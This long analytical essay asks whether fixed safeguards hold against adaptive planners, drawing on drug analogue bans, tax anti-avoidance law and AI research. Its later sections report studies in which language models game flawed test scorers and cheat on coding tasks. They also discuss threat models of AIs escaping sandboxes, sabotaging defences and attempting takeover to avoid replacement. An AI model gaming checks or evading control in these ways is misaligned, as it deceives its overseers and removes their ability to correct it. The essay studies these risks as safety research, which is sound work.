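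Border seizures suggest that the trade also moved to Mexico. US customs officers made 352 seizures of fentanyl and its analogues arriving from China in the 2018 fiscal year, and 10 in the first ten months of fiscal 2020. Seizures from Mexico rose from 220 to 669 over the same period, so the combined total increased from 572 to 679. Criminal groups were importing the ingredients and making fentanyl in Mexico. China's ban can't explain the whole shift, because seizures from China had started falling well before the ban took effect and the groups were already importing more ingredients by 2018. Customs records don't distinguish fentanyl from its analogues, and a count of seizures doesn't measure how much got through.

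Most of the substitute was thus ordinary fentanyl, which was already illegal to traffic, so the traffickers were breaking the law rather than using a loophole. Federal courts sentenced 895 people for trafficking fentanyl in 2019 and 3,639 in 2024, while sentences for analogues rose from 126 to 348, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)*. Human Rights Watch (2021) objected that overdoses involving fentanyl and its analogues had kept rising steeply despite the class ban. That is a fair criticism of the ban as a way to save lives, but it is weak evidence that the ban failed to suppress new analogues, because the ban never covered fentanyl itself.

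### Nitazenes, then orphines

The class bans apply to drugs whose chemical structure resembles fentanyl's. Nitazenes, a family of opioids that chemists developed in the 1950s and never brought to market, have a different core structure, so the bans don't cover them. *Collaborative harm reduction efforts lead to the first detection of 5-cyano isotodesnitazene* attributes the emergence of nitazenes to the restrictions on fentanyl and its derivatives.

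Estonia has unusually complete records of such a switch, although police action rather than a new ban removed the first drug. For years the country had Europe's highest rate of overdose deaths, largely because of fentanyl. Police broke up the main trafficking networks at the end of 2017. Abel-Ollo, Tõnisson and colleagues (2025) report what happened next in *The nitazene epidemic in Estonia*.

| Drug-related deaths in Estonia | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
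|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involving nitazenes | 0 | 3 | 4 | 30 | 57 | 42 |
| Others | 27 | 28 | 35 | 50 | 56 | 58 |
| Total | 27 | 31 | 39 | 80 | 113 | 100 |

Deaths stayed low for about four years before nitazenes took hold, so even if the later deaths were a delayed result of the police action, the delay saved lives. Deaths from other drugs also doubled, so nitazenes don't account for the whole increase. Most of the ten users the researchers interviewed would have preferred carfentanil, a fentanyl analogue, and took nitazenes because dealers had them. Ambulance crews found nitazene overdoses harder to reverse than fentanyl overdoses. Nitazenes, as the second choice, may have been worse for both sides, as with the attacks on American diplomats.

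Nitazenes never came close to replacing fentanyl in the United States. Since January 2020, the DEA (2025) has found them in 1,048 laboratory samples, compared with about 60,000 samples of fentanyl.

Britain banned nitazenes as a class in January 2025 and China did so in July, according to the United Nations drugs office (UNODC, 2025). *Beyond Nitazenes* (Moens, 2026) reports that American laboratory findings of nitazenes almost halved that year, while findings of orphines, another family of very potent opioids, rose from 17 to 165. In Ohio alone, nitazene findings fell by 573, nearly four times the national increase in orphines. The replacement therefore looks partial so far, though laboratories may be slow to recognise a new drug. Orphines have already killed 71 people in Tennessee. But in Scotland, deaths related to nitazenes themselves rose from 76 to 247 in the first year of the British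 ban, according to *Nyt opioid bag stigning i narkodødsfald* (Fruergaard, 2026).

China banned orphines as a class in October 2026. The criminologist Peter Reuter told Moens that there was no particular reason to expect the market to stabilise.

A 2019 bill in Congress would have banned drugs that activate the mu opioid receptor, the site in the body through which morphine works, in an attempt to end the sequence. Fentanyl, nitazenes and orphines all act on this receptor. In the terms used earlier, it is a chokepoint, and a chemist can't avoid it by redesigning the molecule. But the bill's definition also covers valuable medicines, and nobody can be sure a new molecule falls under it without testing the molecule's effects.

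### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish *rules*, which say in advance exactly what is forbidden, from *standards*, which state a general requirement and leave a judge or jury to apply it. "Do not exceed 50 kilometres an hour" is a rule, while "drive with reasonable care" is a standard. In "Rules Versus Standards" (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow pointed out that rules take more work to write than standards but less to apply. Rules are therefore more efficient for conduct that courts see constantly, and standards for conduct that is rare or varied. New loopholes are usually rare and varied at first, which favours standards.

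The United States has had a standard for drug analogues since 1986. The Federal Analogue Act covers substances that resemble a banned drug in both structure and effect, so a new analogue can be illegal as soon as somebody creates it, as *Combating illicit fentanyl* explains. Yet the 7,058 reports from 2016 and 2017 came three decades after the Act, partly because many of the manufacturers were in China, beyond its reach. The Act is also expensive to use because prosecutors need several expert witnesses to prove the similarity, and different juries may reach different conclusions about the same chemical. Some drugs are not covered at all because their effects are unpredictable or combine those of several kinds of drug, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024).

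DEA officials told GAO that they defined the 2018 class by structure alone so that everyone would know which substances it included. The health department would have preferred the definition to include effects too, to avoid banning harmless or useful drugs. All 15 analogues the department had reviewed turned out to be dangerous, but in 1985 the DEA had temporarily banned two analogues that proved to have no potential for abuse, and it had to lift the bans the next year. Civil rights groups worried that people could go to prison over substances that do nothing.

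Tax authorities have more experience with standards. In 1928 an American named Evelyn Gregory wanted some valuable shares her company held, without paying the tax on a dividend. The law exempted shares that changed hands when a company reorganised. She set up a new company, had the old one transfer the shares to it, then dissolved the new company six days after creating it and kept the shares herself. Every step fitted the law's wording, but in 1935 the Supreme Court ruled against her because the new company had no business purpose and the deal was not the kind of reorganisation Congress had meant. The ruling required no change to the statute and applied to a scheme she had already carried out.

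Many countries have since written this idea into law as a *general anti-avoidance rule*, which despite its name is a standard. It typically lets the authorities cancel the benefit of a scheme that follows the words of tax law but defeats their purpose. Suppose a scheme saves £100,000 in tax and the adviser charges £10,000. If a client who loses in court only has to pay the original tax, the scheme is worth trying if the chance of losing is below 90 per cent. A penalty of 25 per cent of the tax, which Canada added to its general rule in 2024, lowers that threshold to 72 per cent. Larger penalties achieved little in SocioHack because a compliant plan could avoid them, but under a general anti-avoidance rule such a plan may still incur the penalty, even if no official foresaw it.

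The effect of such rules is hard to measure because abandoned schemes leave no record. Britain's general rule dates from 2013, but the government had required promoters to report many of their schemes since 2004, and from 2014 it could demand disputed tax in advance. Any later fall in avoidance could be due to all three measures. Australia provides clearer evidence that a standard can fail when judges are unwilling to use it. It had a general rule from 1936, but by the 1970s its High Court was interpreting the rule so narrowly that mass-marketed schemes flourished, and Parliament replaced it in 1981.

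This flexibility makes the law less certain for honest taxpayers. If a company makes a legitimate deal that saves £100,000 in tax, and there is a 10 per cent chance that a court will mistake it for abuse, Canada's penalty brings the expected cost to £12,500. Canada's rule took effect in 1988, but the Supreme Court did not interpret it until 2005, when it decided one case for the taxpayers and another for the government on the same day. Britain tries to limit the uncertainty by applying its rule only when nobody could reasonably regard the scheme as a reasonable thing to do, and by making the tax authority consult an independent panel first. These protections also allow more of the milder schemes to escape the rule.

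### How fast institutions adapt

Gregory's case shows that an institution, unlike a wall or a penalty in an AI's objective, can adapt while its written rules stay fixed. But a court or legislature may take years to adapt.

| What the institution had to deal with | Response | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Gregory's share deal, 1928 | Supreme Court ruling, 1935 | 6 years |
| The expiry date on the 2018 ban on fentanyl analogues | Permanent US ban, 2025 | 7 years |
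| Nitazenes, first found in Estonia in October 2019 | China's class ban, July 2025 | Nearly 6 years |
| Orphines, spreading in the US during 2025 | China's class ban, October 2026 | Less than 2 years |

Some responses are much quicker. The DEA can temporarily ban a new drug after a month's notice, and a legal standard applies to a scheme from the day somebody invents it, although the ruling comes later. China's quicker response to orphines suggests that institutions can learn from one round of the cycle to the next. People avoiding a rule are often faster still, as Kane expected. On average, the first loophole plan the model found in SocioHack's historical systems already matched 44 per cent of the fixes.

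The researchers propose that regulators run such a search themselves before a rule takes effect. That would uncover loopholes sooner, but known loopholes can still be slow to close. One of the simulated systems reproduces the 1984 American law on generic medicines. Under that law, a drug company that sued a generic competitor over a patent could delay the competitor's approval by 30 months, and companies learned to obtain several delays in a row. Congress limited them to one in 2003. Some companies also paid competitors to stay off the market, and in 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that such payments could violate competition law. The patches in the simulation followed roughly the same order and then also restricted "product hopping", in which a company slightly alters a medicine and moves patients to the new version before a generic copy of the old one arrives. Members of Congress already knew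 about that loophole and had introduced bills to close it, but Congress had still not passed them in 2026.

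## Whether the evidence carries over to a planner far more capable than its defenders

Burglars, tax advisers and the AI models in the training experiments consider only a small part of what they could try. They overlook plans, run out of time and misjudge the people guarding against them. A safeguard may have stopped them because of its own strength or because of their limits, and only the first would be a reason to expect it to stop a much more capable planner.

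### Search, cost, speed and prediction

In the earlier example of ten independent layers, about 1,000 of ten trillion plans passed them all, so a planner that could examine a million had one chance in 10,000 of finding one. Against the same layers, a planner that examines ten billion has a 63 per cent chance, and one that examines 100 billion is almost certain to succeed. A longer search doesn't weaken the proofs for the 123 software libraries, because the inputs it would need to find don't exist.

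Searching for another target also takes effort. If a thief values his second-best target at 7 points but learning about it would take 8 points' worth of effort, he gives up. If the effort falls to 1 point, he switches and gains 6. Low rates of displacement among ordinary criminals probably depend a good deal on this effort, which would be slight for a machine that can compare thousands of plans a minute. I therefore expect the criminological findings to carry over least. Carrying out a plan still takes effort and resources, however quickly the plan was found. A kidnapper, for example, still needs a hiding place.

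The effect of a faster planner depends on how quickly the defenders close gaps. Suppose a planner needs 90 days to find a gap, the defenders need 30 days to close it, and then the search starts again. A gap is open 25 per cent of the time. If only the planner becomes ten times faster, a gap is open 77 per cent of the time. If the defenders speed up equally, the figure returns to 25 per cent, but a planner that can do irreversible harm needs only one open gap. Courts and legislatures, which took about six years to deal with some of the loopholes described earlier, would be the first defenders to fall behind a faster planner.

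A more capable planner may also predict its defenders better. If the museum guard picks a wing in her head instead of tossing a coin, and the thief can guess her choice nine times in ten, he meets her on one night in ten instead of one in two. A real coin toss avoids this problem. But locks on one street would probably stop protecting the next street, because that protection depends on burglars not knowing which street has the locks.

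### Plans that overseers wouldn't recognise

In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) considers agents whose possible strategies are too many or too strange for people to hold in their minds. A novice can't foresee a modern chess program's moves, but can still be sure that it won't knock over the board.

A companion article, *Strong uncontainability*, describes a harder case, in which the planner knows facts that its overseers don't, so they wouldn't expect its plan to work even if somebody explained every step. The article's example is a person from the tenth century who is asked how people in the twentieth might cool a house. The person could suggest building somewhere colder or running a stream through the living room, but not air conditioning. Even an exact blueprint wouldn't help, because the person wouldn't know how pressure affects temperature or how electricity can drive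 a compressor.

A defender's map of possible routes is less reliable if the planner may know methods the defender doesn't. The defenders who closed off three suppliers had blocked every route they knew of to a part the planner needed. A planner that knew an unfamiliar way to make the part from common materials would still have a route. Careful defenders can find an ordinary route they missed, but they could look directly at these materials and think them harmless. People who approve plans step by step could make the same mistake.

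Experts can misjudge a good plan even when they know all the relevant facts. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol. In the second game it placed a stone on the fifth line, although players learn to make that kind of move only on the third or fourth. Dharna and colleagues quote David Silver, one of AlphaGo's developers, as saying that Go players thought the operator had made a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and Go players now know the move. The rules of Go are fully known, so this isn't an example of strong uncontainability. But it suggests that overseers may lose the ability to judge a planner's strategy well before the planner discovers any new physics.

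### What would still limit the planner

An agent can be strongly uncontainable in one domain and not in another. Nobody has a surprising winning strategy at noughts and crosses if the game is confined to its nine squares, but that condition is hard to meet. *Real is rich*, another article in the series, points out that someone who wants to win a real game of chess can also annoy the opponent, bribe the referees or switch the pieces when nobody is looking.

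Physical law sets some limits. Chemists understand ordinary reactions well enough to be confident that no agent, however intelligent, will turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents. *Strong uncontainability* also mentions the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations. Their absence would be harder to explain if faster-than-light travel were possible, so it is weak evidence that such travel is impossible. But the article also questions whether we are the first generation to know the true laws of the universe. It leaves open whether a well-designed sandbox with no rich channel to the outside has nearer a 20 or an 80 per cent chance of containing an AI.

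Time and materials are a more practical limit. Suppose an engineer from the twentieth century arrived in the tenth, knowing how an air conditioner works. She would still need tubing, a refrigerant, a compressor and a source of electricity, and she might spend years making the tools to make them. Her neighbours wouldn't understand the project, but they could see her buying copper and building furnaces. Defenders can therefore stop a plan they don't understand by controlling a scarce resource that every version of the plan requires. Faster thinking doesn't remove the time needed to build things. If a plan takes 10 days to devise and 100 to build, a planner that thinks a thousand times faster finishes in just over 100 days instead of 110.

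New machines also need testing, which takes time and may attract attention. A planner can replace some tests with simulations, but only where its model of the world is accurate. All these limits are weakest in mathematics and software, where the planner can build and test a plan inside a computer. The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026 came from such a domain, so they are weaker evidence of how soon AI might surprise people in a factory or a laboratory.

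### Whether more capable models exploit more

An early systematic test supported the pessimists. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in four simulated settings to pursue nine flawed substitutes for the real objective. They made the agents more capable mainly by enlarging their neural networks. In five of the nine cases, larger agents did worse on the real objective, and in four of those five the decline was sudden.

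One of the sudden declines happened at a motorway junction. The researchers wanted shorter journeys but rewarded the agent for average speed. Small networks let the cars they controlled merge with the traffic. Large ones stopped those cars on the slip road so that the more numerous cars on the motorway could go faster. This raised the average speed but left the stopped cars' passengers stranded. Testing only the small networks would have given little warning of this.

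Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained language models on programming problems with a scorer that had three known flaws. Larger models began to reason explicitly about the scorer and how to satisfy it. During training, the main model's pass rate on a complete set of tests peaked at 49 per cent, then fell to 12 per cent, while the rate at which it exploited the flaws rose to about 65 per cent. When the researchers blocked some of the flaws, the model turned to those that remained. Rewarding it for real solutions suppressed the cheating, which quickly returned when they brought back the flawed scorer.

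Comparisons between companies' finished models are less consistent. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, and GPT-5, the best performer, cheated on 54 per cent of one set of tasks. But newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. That decline apparently continued, as Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5 per cent of impossible coding problems, compared with 45 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests.

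*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on longer tasks that they could complete honestly. Skill and cheating were only loosely connected, as six of the models show.

| Model | Tasks completed | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0% | 1.8% |
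| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

The two most successful models were Claude Opus 4.5, which never cheated on the standard tasks, and o3, which cheated in about one attempt in eight. Training seems to affect cheating more than skill does. DeepSeek's two models began as the same network, but only R1-Zero's later training was almost entirely reinforcement learning.

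All 13 models cheated more on the harder versions, which offered the same shortcuts but took about twice as many steps to complete honestly. The increases for the two Claude models are too small to be reliable individually, but the overall pattern is clear. It lends support to a worry raised in *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), which found no clear trend in cheating over time across companies and a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models, but couldn't rule out that the cheating had only moved to harder tasks than it tested.

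*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents build large programs and compared the share of visible tests each program passed with the share of hidden tests it passed. Stronger models had smaller gaps between the two, which looks like the opposite of Pan's result. But the gap partly measures skill, because a weak programmer can fail the hidden tests without trying to cheat. Giving the agents more attempts to improve their programs did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings it widened.

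*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, declines to infer a general effect of scale from comparisons like these, rightly I think. Pan's experiments are better evidence about the effect of capability when training keeps rewarding a flaw, while the newer Claude models show that developers can counteract that effect. Many of the tests are also artificial. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) identifies the main uncertainty as whether models would behave this way under natural conditions.

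None of these measurements shows what a far more capable planner would do, because researchers can count only the exploits they recognise. Thaman accepts that the reported rates are therefore lower bounds. If a model became strongly uncontainable in programming, its measured exploit rate might fall either because it had stopped cheating or because researchers mistook its cheating for good work.

### The dispute over *AI 2027*

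In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. In one of its two endings, American and Chinese AIs join forces, and in 2030 the resulting system kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objected that the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they were. Yet in the same scenario, medicine cures cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, Buterin argued, the second strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

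Some of these defences are fixed and visible. An air filter, for example, works without a list of what it must stop. As a rough guess, better air might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, rapid testing by a factor of 3 and stronger immunity by a factor of 1.5. Together they would cut it by a factor of 18. Someone with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so even measles would stop spreading, or nearly so. Buterin also saw value in defences that would only partly work. An AI that already holds a powerful position has much to lose, so a high chance that its attack would partly fail might deter it from attacking at all.

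Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that a friendly AI of similar ability could foil any particular attack, but doubted that one would exist. He imagined that the leading companies would absorb or crush their rivals, though the published scenario doesn't spell this out. The AIs able to design the defences would then be the ones planning the takeover, and these AIs would fund many impressive safety projects while neglecting those that would stop them. Kokotajlo feared that even a six-month lead would be too large, because the stronger AI might think of a strategy the weaker one had missed. He added that an unhackable power grid would not be enough for France if it then had to fight an army of robots built by the two largest economies.

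Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, replied that six months seems short compared with the years it takes to install physical infrastructure. He also suggested that, to catch sabotage, a company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects, ask human experts for their own 50, and treat a good idea missing from the AI's list as a warning. Kokotajlo answered that people would rarely agree on whether an omission was suspicious. Strong uncontainability makes the test harder still, because the experts can notice a missing idea only if they are able to think of it themselves.

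Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, thought that AIs would also have to stop people from learning how to check the AIs' aims. That might seriously constrain AIs only somewhat more capable than people. Yudkowsky, who had not yet read Buterin's post, raised the more ordinary obstacle that people often fail to build defences beforehand even when they could. His example of such a defence was an AI that could talk people out of delusions that other AIs had encouraged.

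Steven Byrnes had already examined the hope that good AIs would protect the world from bad ones, in "What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?" (2022). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with the full range of human mental abilities.) He thought that even equally intelligent good and bad AIs might not have equal chances, because destroying things is often easier than protecting them, and because a well-behaved AI must respect laws and its owners' wishes, while an out-of-control one can steal, lie and threaten. This weakens Buterin's reply more than it weakens the case for fixed safeguards, because a filter already installed in the ceiling works without anyone's permission.

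Kokotajlo accepted that real events would probably be messier than the scenario and that slower progress would leave more time to develop defences. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how quickly one AI pulls ahead and whether any comparable AI is on the defenders' side.

### For ever, or long enough

*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* uses the theory of computation to defend a version of the claim that no fixed safeguard would hold forever. This is different from claiming that none would hold long enough to matter. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program will eventually stop. It follows that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program would harm people. If one could, someone could add a harmful act to the end of a harmless program, so that the harm occurs only if the program stops,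 and then use the procedure to find out whether it stops.

This rules out a perfect judge of all programs, but someone could still prove that one particular program is safe in some respect. It also has no bearing on the one-time pad, which doesn't judge programs. The claim that "none would hold for ever" is therefore false if it means every fixed safeguard, but it is much more plausible for safeguards meant to cover a rich domain, where new plans keep appearing outside the blocked set.

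Whether a safeguard lasts long enough depends on how fast the planner improves and how much time the defenders need. Buterin cites a 2025 estimate that the length of tasks AIs can do on their own was doubling about every seven months. If capability in general grows at very roughly that pace, a safeguard that fails once the planner is 16 times as capable as today will last four doublings, or 28 months. That is enough if the defenders need a year to build a replacement. If AIs speed up their own development until capability doubles every month, the same safeguard lasts four months.

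Thaman's experiment provides some direct evidence on this second claim. Simple, fixed changes, such as stricter checks and less access to files, cut the average exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent without a significant loss of completed tasks. But the models hadn't been trained against these changes, and Thaman expects such measures to become less effective unless people keep revising them. The sudden declines Pan found are a reason not to assume that a safeguard will weaken gradually enough for anyone to notice.

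But the first planner to make a serious attempt may not be far more capable than its defenders. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that an AI facing replacement within months may accept a small chance of success instead of waiting for a better plan. Other AIs may try early because they overestimate their chances. A safeguard that would be useless against a superintelligence could still stop these attempts and show people what the AIs were trying to do.
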